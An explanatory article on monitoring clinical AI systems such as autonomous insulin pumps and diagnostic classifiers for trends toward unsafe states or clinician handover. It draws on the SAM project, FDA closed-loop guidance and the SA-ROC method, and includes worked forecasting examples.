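# Trend monitoring of clinical AI: detecting movement toward an unsafe state or a handover to a clinician

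## Why the direction of an AI system's behaviour matters in patient care

Trend monitoring of clinical AI means following an AI system's outputs over time, so that staff notice when the system is moving toward danger and can step in before a patient is harmed. Checking outputs one at a time can miss this movement, because a system can stay within its limits for hours or months while each output moves it a little closer to danger, as can happen with an insulin infusion in intensive care.

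*Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) describes a scenario for a future insulin pump. The patient is 68, has type 2 diabetes and has developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after pneumonia. The pump delivers insulin into a vein, while a sampling device in a central vein measures blood sugar continuously. The pump's software uses those readings to set the infusion rate and learns how much insulin this patient needs. It may cross soft limits, which signal that a clinician will soon have to take over, but it must never exceed hard limits.

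*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports how a trainer at one hospital took the scenario further. The plan might be one to two millilitres of insulin an hour, under a regime that goes up to four. The pump has reached four, fifteen minutes have passed, and the blood sugar is still 25 millimoles per litre (a healthy level is mostly below 8). The trainer asked, "Does it then go up to six?", and whether it would go to eight or 12 after that.

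If the pump's hard limit is 12, a check that compares each dose with the limit will pass every one of those rates. The problem is visible only in the sequence, because the insulin keeps rising and the blood sugar does not respond.

An insulin dose can keep rising for many reasons. The same trainer mentioned steroids and adrenaline, which both alter blood sugar, a feed that staff have just started or stopped, and other drugs that come dissolved in dextrose, which is itself a sugar. A needle may have come loose, so that the insulin never reaches the patient. Or the patient may need a lot of insulin, and the pump is working correctly. These causes call for different responses, and some make a further increase dangerous. If the feed stops while the infusion is running at its highest rate, for example, blood sugar can fall much too low. A rising dose is therefore a reason for someone to check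 the patient, but it does not prove that the pump has failed.

### The SAM project and its five considerations

The question of when such a pattern should worry someone comes from SAM (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems), a British project under the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. The project brought together a human factors consultancy, the health service's digital agency and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital, and delivered its final report in February 2022.

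In an early paper from the project, *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2019) asked when a pump that is having difficulty controlling blood sugar should raise the alarm, and noted that this choice trades accuracy against timeliness. Fifteen minutes of flat readings may mean only that the last dose increase has not yet taken effect. After an hour there is less doubt, but the patient has spent that hour without effective treatment and the nurse has less time to respond. A year later, Sujan and colleagues wrote that the pump should predict that it will lose control of the blood sugar, sound an alarm, post an alert in the electronic record and prompt the nurse to take over, and that the nurse should be able to review its past doses and its forecast. They did not say how the pump would make this prediction.

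The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, the project's practical advice to hospitals, has eight parts, ranging from staff training to incident review. One part covers the standard operating procedure that hospitals should write for monitoring the AI, and lists five considerations for it. The first is whether staff check the AI routinely (proactive monitoring) or only respond to its alerts (reactive monitoring). The second is the frequency of checks, which should be high enough to keep staff aware of the situation but not so high that checking cancels the gain in efficiency. The third, on trends, is the question "does the monitoring indicate progression to an unsafe state or imminent point of handover?" The fourth, escalation, is whether the person monitoring needs a second opinion or higher authority before acting. The fifth, architecture, is whether the AI monitors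 itself, another part of the care system monitors it independently, or both.

A hospital can deal with four of these questions by making a decision and recording it, but someone has to answer the question about trends repeatedly, from data, during treatment. The guidance gives no method for doing this. It does not specify a quantity to follow, a baseline to compare it with, or a size of change that should count as a warning.

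The question also covers two events, an unsafe state and a handover, that may not occur together. In an unsafe state, the condition of the AI system, the patient and the care around them makes harm likely unless someone acts. A handover is the transfer of control from the AI system to a clinician. A pump may reach the limit of how far it can adjust the dose while the patient is still well, or still have plenty of room to adjust it when the patient is close to danger.

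### How the SAM team worked, and what it could not observe

The SAM team studied one English intensive care unit with 16 beds, about 100 nurses and some 1,300 patients a year, many of whom receive six to 12 infusions at once. Between May and November 2019 the team interviewed 26 people: 13 members of hospital staff, five technology developers, four regulators and four former intensive care patients. Each interview lasted 20 to 45 minutes and used the insulin case at several levels of automation, from a nurse adjusting the pump by hand to the learning pump described above.

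Alongside the interviews, the team examined the work for hazards. The project page, the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, lists three methods. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method is used to study how everyday tasks vary and affect one another. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach is used to work through a task and identify the mistakes a person could make. The third, NHS Digital's SMART approach, came with software that the team used to map the infusion process as it would run with an autonomous pump.

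These methods can help identify what might go wrong. They cannot show how often it does, or how early anyone could foresee it, because no autonomous pump was in use on the unit. Smart pumps of the time could check the drug and the patient's identity, which Sujan and colleagues placed at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5; the learning pump was level 5. The staff and patients were discussing a device that none of them had worked with, so SAM produced no dose records to check for a trend and no real takeovers to time. The interviewees were all from the United Kingdom and spoke before the pandemic.

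The scenario is still ahead of practice. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) still treats AI in these pumps as a prospect, and reports that only 9% to 15% of American hospitals have connected their smart pumps to the electronic record. Without that connection, a pump has no easy way to detect that a doctor has started steroids. Most practical experience of automatic insulin dosing comes from devices that people with diabetes use at home, many of which follow fixed control rules and do not learn. These devices provide useful evidence about limits, alarms and takeovers, but much weaker evidence about a system that changes its own behaviour.

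### Closed loops, awareness and reliance

The insulin pump is an example of closed-loop control, in which a measurement determines an action and the action changes the next measurement, without a person in between. On today's wards, a nurse reads the blood sugar result and adjusts the insulin rate according to a protocol. Automating that step can hide a problem for a while. If a patient slowly becomes resistant to insulin, a good controller keeps raising the dose to hold the blood sugar in range. Someone who watches only the blood sugar will see nothing wrong until the controller can no longer compensate.

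The University of York guidance warns that taking the nurse out of the loop may also cause staff to lose situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley's widely used 1995 definition of situation awareness has three parts: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting how the situation is likely to develop. Trend monitoring depends most on projection. An intensive care nurse told Sujan and colleagues that an automatic pump would save her only seconds, because she checks the pumps while assessing the patient anyway. During those checks, she also notices when a dose has gone up for the third time.

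How much awareness clinicians lose is uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from aircraft, cars and control rooms. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, found that the medical literature rarely mentioned these "out-of-the-loop" problems and had not systematically evaluated them in prospective studies.

The evidence is better on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system uncritically once it has worked well for some time. It leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice. Sujan and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors who were not heart specialists interpreted electrocardiograms with decision support. Their accuracy fell from 56% to 48% when the support was wrong. Another study found about a third more prescribing errors when the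 software missed a problem or gave wrong advice.

These experiments tested individual wrong outputs, not a slowly rising dose. We can infer from them that a slow rise is probably harder to catch, because each step looks much like the one before it and the pump raises no alarm. A hospital cannot solve this problem by adding alarms freely. *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Pool and Salmon, 2022) cites an estimate that a professional in intensive care can face more than 1,000 alarms in a shift, and people exposed to so many alarms respond late or stop responding.

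### Three kinds of drift

A pump can become less safe over months without any single treatment looking unusual. This is an example of drift, a lasting change in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy from a stated baseline. The baseline is the period or data set that defines the system's normal behaviour.

The inputs to a clinical AI system may change, for example when a hospital buys sensors that read slightly higher than the old ones, or when a unit begins to admit patients older than those in the training data. The relation between inputs and outcomes may also change. A new variant of a virus, for instance, can make a given oxygen level more dangerous than it used to be. Clinical practice may change too, and if doctors start feeding patients earlier or ordering a blood test sooner, the data that reach the system will also change.

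Changes in practice are hard to interpret because the AI can cause them. If a sepsis alert prompts doctors to treat early, fewer of the patients it flags will develop severe sepsis, and a simple count of those cases will make the alert look less accurate.

Some of the people Sujan and colleagues interviewed proposed locking the algorithm so that it could not keep learning after release. Developers would train a separate copy on new data and release it only after extensive testing. Locking removes one source of change and makes the system's behaviour easier to trace. But it does not protect against the kinds of drift just described, because sensors, patients and doctors change whether or not the algorithm does.

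### Two time scales and four kinds of system

The rising dose and the slow drift need separate monitoring. Within one patient's treatment, the relevant period is minutes to hours, and the natural comparison is with that patient's earlier readings. The usual response is to hand control to a clinician. Across a whole deployment (all the patients a system serves), the relevant period is weeks to months, and the comparison is with a baseline drawn from many patients. The response may be to restrict or withdraw the system.

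Clinicians need to monitor both individual patients and pooled records, because each can reveal problems that the other misses. A pump that gives everyone slightly too much insulin may never cause an alarming glucose curve in any one patient, but the excess will show in the pooled records. A monthly average, however, will not show that one patient was in danger for an hour. Pooled monitoring may also take months to gather enough cases to tell a real change from chance, since a unit that treats 1,300 patients a year sees about 25 a week, and only some of them need insulin.

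What counts as a trend also depends on what the system does, and four kinds of clinical AI differ enough to be worth distinguishing.

| Kind of system | Example | Movement within one patient's care | Movement across the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, which adjusts treatment itself | Insulin pump | Dose rises without the expected effect | Typical doses creep up or down |
| Risk alert, which estimates a danger and warns staff | Sepsis warning | Score climbs or swings from hour to hour | Alerts become more or less frequent |
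| Image reader, which looks for disease in scans or photographs | Detection of diabetic eye disease | Usually none, as each image is a separate case | Share of positive findings shifts |
| Conversational system, which exchanges messages with patients or staff | Symptom checker, therapy chatbot | Advice grows less safe as the conversation goes on | Tone or content of answers changes after an update |

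The trend in the insulin case is easier to interpret because it includes the controller's own actions. Trends in risk alerts are harder to interpret. If one patient's sepsis score climbs all afternoon, the patient is most likely getting worse and the system is working as intended. A rise in scores across the whole hospital in the same week could come from an outbreak or from a change in how a laboratory reports a test. Someone has to check the scores against the patients and the laboratory's records to find out which.

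## Unsafe states, limits and handover points

Staff can tell whether an AI system is moving toward danger only if someone has decided where the danger begins. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, provides some of the terms for this. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards (Johner Institute, *hazard and hazardous situation*). The 2019 edition defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment (quoted in Outsourced Pharma, 2021). The table applies these terms, along with fault, error and unsafe state, to an insulin pump.

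| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Insulin, which lowers blood sugar whether or not the patient needs it |
| Fault | A part that no longer works as specified | The glucose sensor reads too high |
| Error | A wrong output, or a wrong action by a person | The pump sets too high a dose from that reading |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose someone to a hazard | The excess insulin is running into the patient |
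| Unsafe state | Harm becomes likely unless someone acts | Blood sugar is falling fast and nobody has noticed |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health | The patient has a seizure |

An unsafe state can also arise without any fault or error. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists disturbances to the patient's physiology as a cause of hazards, separate from broken components, software failures and user mistakes. For example, an unsafe state can arise when staff properly stop feeding a patient for a scan. A fault may also never lead to an unsafe state, for instance when a sensor comes loose while a nurse is at the bedside.

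"Hazardous situation" is too broad to define the state that trend monitoring should detect movement toward, because every patient on an insulin infusion is exposed to a hazard from the moment the infusion starts. An unsafe state begins later, after an interval that varies. According to *hazardous situation* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's official vocabulary, exposure may cause harm immediately or over a period of time. For an AI that reads medical images, the period can be months. A wrong report doesn't injure anyone directly, as the Johner Institute points out about incorrect information in general. The unsafe state is a missed cancer that nobody will look for again before it spreads.

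A hospital still has to decide what "likely" means. It might say that a patient on the pump is in an unsafe state when, if nobody intervenes, their blood sugar has more than a one in 20 chance of falling below 4 millimoles per litre within the next hour. Clinicians may argue about these numbers, but they need some numbers to tell whether a trend is approaching an unsafe state.

### How reasonable steps use up a safety margin

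People can approach an unsafe state through a series of decisions that each look sensible. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents, gave the best-known account of this in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers press for lower costs, and workers look for ways to save effort. Day-to-day variation looks random, but under these two steady pressures it adds up to a migration toward the safety boundary.

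Rasmussen's examples include the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the system had added equipment, accepted excess loads and passengers, tightened schedules and changed the docking procedure. Each was trying to work efficiently and could not see how the others' choices had affected the ship's safety.

He also explained that safeguards tend to weaken unnoticed because, in a system with several layers of protection, breaking one has no immediate visible effect while the others still hold. How far one person can safely go therefore depends on what other people have done to the remaining layers.

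The same could happen on a ward with automatic insulin pumps. Suppose the pumps' warnings interrupt nurses too often, so the ward raises the dose that triggers them. This is reasonable because nurses also check each pump every hour. Some months later, the ward drops the hourly check for pumps that have not given a warning, which is also reasonable if warnings come early. After both changes, a dose can climb for hours before anyone looks at it. The algorithm has not changed, and its dose records would show nothing unusual until a patient needed an exceptionally high dose.

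The model describes a tendency and does not measure how fast a given organisation is drifting. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later computer simulation, reproduced the drift under various scenarios, so the pressures Rasmussen described are enough in principle to produce it. Evidence from hospitals is mostly descriptive. *Know Your Client and Know Your Team*, a study of patients' transitions between care settings, applied a related model and concluded that nurses and other staff often work at the margins of acceptable performance.

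Rasmussen doubted that wider margins would solve the problem, because people adapt to them and use them up. He recommended making the boundaries visible to the people who work near them and letting those people practice coping at the boundaries. For clinical AI, this would mean displaying how close the system is to a limit, and recording changes to staffing and checks alongside changes to the software.

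### Soft limits, hard limits and authority

The University of York recommends that hospitals define a limit of authority, the point beyond which the AI may not continue without a clinician. As part of this, they should consider soft limits, which give notice of a handover, and set hard limits. In the trainer's insulin case, a hospital might choose a soft limit of four millilitres an hour, the top of the usual regime. The pump could go up to six without approval, but would need a nurse's approval to go higher. It could never exceed 12, the hard limit, even with approval.

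The limit of six depends on how much authority the pump has. York asks whether the pump's authority should be the same as a clinician's or lower. If nurses on the unit must call a doctor before going above six, a pump with a nurse's authority has to stop there too. Its limit should arguably be lower, since a nurse can see that the feed has stopped and the pump may not be able to. Authority also covers decisions other than dose size. The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether a device chooses its own treatment target, such as a blood sugar level. A pump that can change its target could stay within every dose limit while aiming at the wrong level.

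A hospital can impose a hard limit only on something the AI controls. It can stop a pump from delivering more than 12 millilitres an hour, but it cannot guarantee that the patient's blood sugar stays above 4 mmol/L. A limit on blood sugar can only trigger a response from the system or the staff, so it must be set at a level that gives them time to act.

Hard limits can also apply to more than the current dose. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider limits on the total amount delivered over time, including any amount the body has not yet responded to, and on how fast delivery may change. These limits help guard against gradual changes. For example, a pump whose rate climbs slowly to 11 millilitres an hour never exceeds a limit of 12, but it could exceed a limit on the total delivered in eight hours.

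The handover point is the latest moment a transfer can begin and still give the clinician enough time to act safely. Suppose a patient's blood sugar will reach 4 mmol/L in 40 minutes if it keeps falling at its current rate. The nurse needs 10 minutes to notice the warning, understand it and change the infusion, and the insulin already in the body will keep lowering blood sugar for another 20. The handover point is then 10 minutes away. The soft limit has to come before it, with some allowance for errors in these estimates, including the forecast of 40 minutes. But a limit that comes too early will produce many warnings about patients who would have recovered without help.

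York uses "safe state" to mean what the AI does after it has given up control, such as switching off or standing by. This is not the opposite of an unsafe state, since a pump can be safely switched off while its patient is in serious danger.

### The FDA's terms for closed-loop devices

The FDA's non-binding guidance covers closed-loop devices such as insulin systems, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. Three of its terms describe how automatic operation begins and ends.

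Entrance criteria are the information a device needs about the patient, itself and the surroundings before it starts an automatic mode. Exit criteria are the information it gives the user when an automatic mode is ending. A fallback mode is the mode it enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. For example, if a sensor disconnects, a drug pump might switch to a preset rate, notify the user, and show how much drug it has given and why it changed mode.

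These terms only partly overlap with York's. The FDA defines a fallback mode as starting with a fault, whereas a pump can reach a soft limit with every part working. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA uses the idea more broadly to include disturbances in the patient that prevent a device from delivering treatment as intended. Its definition of exit criteria covers what the user should learn when automatic operation ends, but doesn't set a level at which it should end.

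The guidance's advice on displays comes closest to addressing York's question about trends. The FDA recommends that a device show when it is approaching safe operating limits or cannot control the patient's condition safely. Its example is a delivery rate that has stayed at the maximum for longer than expected without achieving its goal, which is very close to what the trainer at the hospital described. The FDA does not specify how long "longer than expected" is.

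The FDA says the document is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and advises manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency. But it does ask them to describe the model, how they trained it, and whether the training and test data represent the intended patients. These descriptions do not establish how far a pump that keeps learning during treatment, as in the SAM scenario, may change its own behaviour before someone has to review it.

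### Systems that classify

A system that only classifies, such as an image reader, produces a score for each patient, so limits on dose do not apply to it. Uncertain cases are usually handed over to a person. *The Fuzzy ROC* (Parmigiani, 2019) describes classifiers with a grey zone between low and high scores, which let an algorithm handle the safe cases and people handle the complex ones. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method for setting limits, called the Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic (SA-ROC).

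Clinicians begin by choosing how reliable the system must be before it may act alone. They set a minimum positive predictive value (PPV), the share of patients flagged as having the disease who do have it, and a minimum negative predictive value (NPV), the share of patients cleared who are in fact free of it. Kim and colleagues write these minimums as α⁺ and α⁻. The method then tries every score in a local data set as a possible threshold *t*, and divides the scores into three zones:

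- The rule-in zone contains scores at or above *t*⁺, the lowest threshold at which PPV is at least α⁺.
- The rule-out zone contains scores below *t*⁻, the highest threshold at which NPV is at least α⁻.
- The grey zone contains the scores in between, and a clinician must review every case that falls there.

The size of the grey zone shows how much work the system leaves to people. Kim and colleagues report the percentage of patients in it and also calculate an area:

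Γ = FPR(*t*⁻) × (1 − TPR(*t*⁺))

Here FPR(*t*⁻) is the share of healthy patients whom the system fails to rule out, and 1 − TPR(*t*⁺) is the share of patients with the disease whom it fails to rule in. A smaller area means the system can handle more cases alone at the chosen reliability.

The targets apply to each zone as a whole. If the rule-out zone has an NPV of 99%, a patient with a very low score may be almost certain to be healthy, while one just below the boundary has less than a 99% chance of being healthy.

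Kim and colleagues tested the method on two FDA-cleared breast cancer algorithms, using 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 of which showed cancer. The first algorithm had the higher area under the curve (AUC), at 0.928 against 0.882. AUC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. But when the researchers required a rule-out zone with no missed cancers, the second algorithm could rule out 290 cases and the first only 167, a difference of 123 (95% confidence interval 87 to 150). At reliability targets below 95%, the first algorithm's grey zone shrank faster. A hospital therefore cannot tell from AUC alone which system will need fewer handovers at the reliability it wants.

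The "100% safe" result is less certain than it sounds. The boundary for that target is the lowest score among the 400 cancers in the data. Even if nothing changed, about one in 400 new cancers can be expected to score lower, and the system would rule them out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries at such high targets depend on very few cases. The study was also retrospective, and cancers made up 40% of its data, whereas fewer than one woman in 100 has the disease in ordinary screening.

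Sending a case to a person does not guarantee a correct answer either. The radiologists who originally read the mammograms also struggled with the ones in the grey zone.

### One uncertain case and a growing number of them

The zones determine how the system handles each patient, but they do not show whether uncertain cases are becoming more common. Suppose a clinic reads 1,000 scans a month and 150 fall in the grey zone. Over the next three months, that number rises to 180, 210 and 250. The system correctly sends every one of these cases to a radiologist. The radiologists now see about 12 a day instead of seven, and they could easily attribute the increase to a busy season.

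The increase still needs an explanation. If it comes from drift in the inputs, for instance because of a new scanner, the rule-in and rule-out zones may be less reliable than the clinic intended, and nobody is reviewing the cases that fall there.

A change in disease prevalence alone can cause this. Suppose a rule-in boundary catches 60% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 2% of those without it. With the same algorithm and boundary, PPV is about 95% where 40% of patients have the disease, 77% where 10% have it, and 23% where 1% have it.

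A shrinking grey zone can also indicate a problem. If a new scanner lowers the scores of patients with cancer, some of them will move from the grey zone into the rule-out zone. Radiologists will review fewer cases, and the system will miss more cancers. A clinic therefore needs a baseline for the share of cases in each zone, and someone to investigate a lasting change in either direction.

### Four hard cases

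An AI system can work correctly while the patient deteriorates, as when an insulin pump compensates for growing insulin resistance. A device that adjusts drugs to keep blood pressure steady can also mask internal bleeding. The FDA warns that staff may miss the deterioration because the alarm on the patient monitor never sounds. The patient is in an unsafe state even though there is no fault or error, so the definition of an unsafe state has to include the patient as well as the AI. The soft limit has to apply to the amount of drug the device needs to keep blood pressure normal, because a limit on the pressure itself would not help.

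A system's outputs can also stay steady when they ought to change. A device that gives oxygen to newborns may rely on a pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen through the skin. The FDA notes that oximeters can become less accurate at low oxygen levels. If the reading stays the same while the true level falls, the device will not increase the oxygen, and its record will be flat. Monitoring trends in the outputs alone cannot detect this. The neonatal unit needs an independent measurement, such as a blood gas test, and a limit on how long staff may go without one. A sepsis score can mislead in the same way when it stays level only because no new blood results have arrived.

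Staffing can move the handover point even when the AI system and the patient have not changed. In the earlier insulin example, the nurse needed ten minutes and the handover point was ten minutes away. If she is helping with a cardiac arrest and needs 25 minutes, the handover point passed five minutes ago, although the pump is still within its limits. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider users' reaction time when they design fallback modes that need a response, but a manufacturer cannot know who will be free on a particular night. A ward that is short of staff therefore has to use earlier soft limits or keep fewer patients on automatic control. Having nobody free does not by itself put a stable patient in an unsafe state, but it leaves the ward less time to respond if the patient's condition changes.

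Two limits can also conflict. During an operation, one control loop may keep the patient unconscious while another keeps blood pressure up. Because anaesthetics can lower blood pressure, the FDA recommends that manufacturers study how such loops affect each other. If the patient needs more anaesthetic when the blood pressure drug is already at its maximum rate, increasing the anaesthetic may push blood pressure too low, but leaving it unchanged may let the patient wake. The handover point has to come earlier, while the clinician can still keep the patient within both limits. The hospital must also decide in advance which limit takes priority if nobody responds in time.

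Classifiers involve a similar trade-off between reliability and workload. In SA-ROC, clinicians can fix any two of rule-in reliability, rule-out reliability and the share of cases for human review, and the data then determine the best achievable value of the third. A clinic that wants an NPV of 99%, a PPV of 95% and no more than 10% of cases for review may have no pair of thresholds that achieves all three. If the grey zone then grows to 20%, the clinic must find more radiolog­ists' time or accept lower reliability. Rasmussen's model suggests that a busy clinic will tend to lower its reliability targets gradually unless someone has to approve each change.

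## Trends within one patient's treatment

To set a handover point, such as requiring a nurse to step in within ten minutes, someone must first estimate when the patient's blood sugar or the pump's dose will reach a limit. Within one patient's treatment, that estimate has to come from a few hours of readings. A trend signal is a rule that uses these readings to warn that the system is moving toward a limit.

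### What the rule has to specify

"Call the nurse if the insulin keeps going up" is too vague to be a trend signal, because two people could apply it to the same record and disagree about whether to call. A hospital or manufacturer has to settle eight points in advance. The table shows one way to settle them for an intensive care pump with a soft limit of 8 units of insulin an hour and a hard limit of 10. The doses, limits and times in the table and in the calculations based on it are invented.

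| Part | Question it settles | Insulin example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What do we follow? | All the insulin the pump gives automatically, in units per hour |
| Baseline | What is normal for this patient? | The hourly rates, and their usual variation, over six stable hours |
| Window | Which readings count? | The last five hourly rates |
| Direction | Which way is worrying? | Upward (a separate rule covers a falling dose) |
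| Limit | What is the dose approaching? | 8 units an hour (soft), 10 (hard) |
| Forecast horizon | How far ahead do we trust the forecast? | Four hours, the span of the window |
| Required confidence | How sure must we be that the dose is rising? | The 95% interval for the slope lies wholly above zero |
| Action | What happens after a warning? | The nurse checks the line, the feed and the blood sugar, then decides whether to take over |

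The window supplies the readings for the current forecast and moves forward every hour, while the baseline stays fixed. Without the baseline, a dose that rose slowly over two days would look normal at every check, because each five-hour window would differ little from the one before. The baseline also shows which changes are routine for the patient, such as a rise of one unit whenever a feed starts.

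### Estimating the time to a limit

The simplest forecast fits a straight line through the readings in the window and extends it:

time to limit = (limit − current fitted value) / slope

The current fitted value is the height of the line at the latest reading. It is less sensitive than the reading itself to a single odd value.

Suppose the pump gives patient A 4.0, 4.6, 5.1, 5.8 and 6.3 units an hour at five successive hourly checks. The fitted line rises by 0.58 units per hour each hour and is now at 6.32. At that rate, it would reach the soft limit in (8 − 6.32) / 0.58, or about 2.9 hours. It would reach the hard limit in about 6.3 hours, but this estimate is only a rough guide because it is beyond the four-hour horizon.

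The readings scatter a little around the line, so the slope and the current value are both uncertain. After allowing for this, the 95% interval for the time to the soft limit runs from about 2.5 to 3.4 hours. A cautious rule uses the lower end:

warn when the lower bound of time to limit ≤ takeover time + treatment delay

Takeover time is the time a nurse needs to notice the warning, understand the situation and act. The treatment delay is the time before that action has an effect. The FDA asks manufacturers to account for several parts of this delay: the sensor's lag, the pump's start-up delay and the time the patient's body takes to respond. The body's response is often the slowest part. Rapid-acting insulin injected under the skin starts to work in 15 to 20 minutes and peaks after one to two hours (Pinnaro and Tansey, 2021, *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes*).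 Insulin given into a vein works sooner.

If the hospital allows 15 minutes for takeover and an hour for treatment, the rule should warn when the lower bound falls to 75 minutes. Patient A's lower bound is about 148 minutes, so there is no warning yet. Suppose the next two rates are 6.9 and 7.5. At the first of these checks, the lower bound is 93 minutes, which is still too long for a warning. At the second, it is 36 minutes, so the nurse gets the warning about 40 minutes late.

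The formula is correct here, but it leaves out the hour between checks. A hospital that checks hourly has to add that hour, raising the threshold to 135 minutes. The warning then comes with the 6.9 reading, nearly two hours before the expected crossing. Checking every ten minutes would also solve the problem, with a smaller addition to the threshold.

### A noisy record with the same average

Patient B receives 4.0, 5.4, 4.6, 6.6 and 5.2 units an hour. The mean is 5.16, the same as for patient A, so a display of average doses would not distinguish them. The 95% interval for patient A's fitted slope is 0.53 to 0.63. Patient B's fitted slope is 0.36, with a 95% interval from about −0.56 to 1.28, so patient B's dose may be rising faster than patient A's or may not be rising at all.

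This record also shows a flaw in using the lower bound alone, which is that noisier records trigger earlier warnings. Patient B's current fitted value is 5.88, but the scatter is so wide that its interval extends past 8. The lower bound of the time to the soft limit is therefore zero, and the rule would warn immediately. To prevent this, the table requires the slope's interval to be entirely above zero before the time to limit counts.

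More readings would settle the question. If the scatter around the line has standard deviation σ and the rule uses *n* equally spaced readings, the standard error of the slope is:

SE = σ × √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1)))

Doubling the window from five hourly readings to ten cuts the error in the slope to about a third. If patient B's dose continued in the same way for five more hours, the interval for the slope would narrow to about 0.13 to 0.59, and the hospital could conclude that the dose was rising. By then the fitted dose would be about 7.7, almost at the soft limit. This five-hour wait is an example of the trade-off between accuracy and timeliness that Sujan and colleagues described in general terms.

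All of these intervals are too narrow. The usual formula assumes that each reading departs from the line independently of the others, but a controller works out each dose partly from what it has just given and how the patient responded. A dose above the line at two o'clock will probably still be above it at three. In a long series where neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true uncertainty in the slope is about 1.7 times what the formula gives. Patient A's trend would still be clear after that correction, but borderline trends would not. Five readings are too few to estimate the correlation. A hospital can estimate the rule's false alarms more reliably by running it on past patients' records and counting how often it would have warned about a dose that then settled by itself.

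### Why the dose can show trouble before the blood sugar

While a controller can still compensate for a growing problem, the problem shows in the dose and not in the blood sugar. Once the controller reaches its maximum output, which engineers call saturation, the problem starts to show in the blood sugar too.

The next table continues patient A's case. It assumes that the need for insulin keeps growing by 0.58 units per hour each hour, that the pump holds blood sugar at 8 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) while it can, and that blood sugar then rises by 0.5 mmol/L each hour for every unit per hour the pump falls short.

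| Hours after the 6.3 reading | Insulin needed (units/hour) | Insulin delivered (units/hour) | Blood sugar (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 12.6 |

An alarm set at a blood sugar of 10 would sound about ten hours after the 6.3 reading, while the trend signal with the 135-minute threshold would warn after one hour. The gap would be narrower in practice, because a real controller responds to error, so blood sugar would rise slightly as the need grew. A careful nurse might notice that rise, but the trend signal would still come before the alarm.

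Once the delivered dose reaches the pump's maximum of 10, its slope falls to zero, and a rule based only on slope would classify the most dangerous part of the record as stable. From then on, the useful measure is how long the pump has been at its maximum.

Saturation is a familiar problem in the insulin devices that people with diabetes use at home. These devices combine a glucose sensor, a pump and a control algorithm. Most are "hybrid" systems, in which the user still enters meals. Ware, Wilinska and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm*, explain that many of these systems have difficulty controlling glucose during illness, before menstruation or after fatty meals, often because built-in safety limits cap the insulin that the algorithm may give. Users then add insulin by hand, sometimes too much.

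The Cambridge system, which adapts to its user over time, has a "Boost" button that raises automatic insulin delivery by about 35%. The user chooses how long Boost lasts, and it turns off early if glucose returns to target. Ware and colleagues compared days with and without Boost for 76 people who used it often. Glucose was above 16.7 mmol/L (300 mg/dL) for 2.4% of the time on Boost days and 1.0% on other days. Time with low glucose was practically the same. The researchers thought people pressed the button because their glucose was high, which is plausible, but they did not record anyone's reasons. Because they compared whole days, they also could not tell whether Boost brought any particular episode of high glucose under control.

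Boost complicates a trend signal. If patient A's pump had a Boost button, pressing it would raise the dose from 6.3 to about 8.5 units an hour, past the soft limit, with no change in the patient. The record has to show who or what changed the dose, and it has to include all the insulin. On the MiniMed 780G, a widely used home system, the algorithm adjusts a background rate called basal insulin. When that rate has reached its maximum and glucose is above 6.7 mmol/L (120 mg/dL), the pump adds correction doses as often as every five minutes, according to MiniMed's *SmartGuard technology*. A graph of the basal rate alone would stay flat at its maximum while total insulin kept rising.

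### Where a straight line misleads

Straight-line forecasts work when a change is gradual and steady, but not when a fault is sudden. If a pump gives 4, 4, 4, 4 and then 8 units an hour, the fitted line ends at 6.4 and rises by 0.8 each hour. The formula then puts the soft limit two hours away, although the dose has already reached it. The interval for the slope also includes zero, so the rule gives no warning. A trend signal therefore has to run alongside an ordinary check of each reading against its limit.

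A less obvious error is to fit a straight line to risk scores that are accelerating. Suppose a sepsis alert gives a patient scores of 0.10, 0.18, 0.31 and 0.48 in successive hours, and the hospital wants a doctor at the bedside before the score reaches 0.70. A straight line fitted to these scores reaches 0.70 in 1.9 hours. But the scores are accelerating, and a probability cannot rise in a straight line indefinitely. If we convert them to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), they rise by almost the same amount each hour, and the estimate falls to 1.3 hours, which gives the doctor about a third less time.

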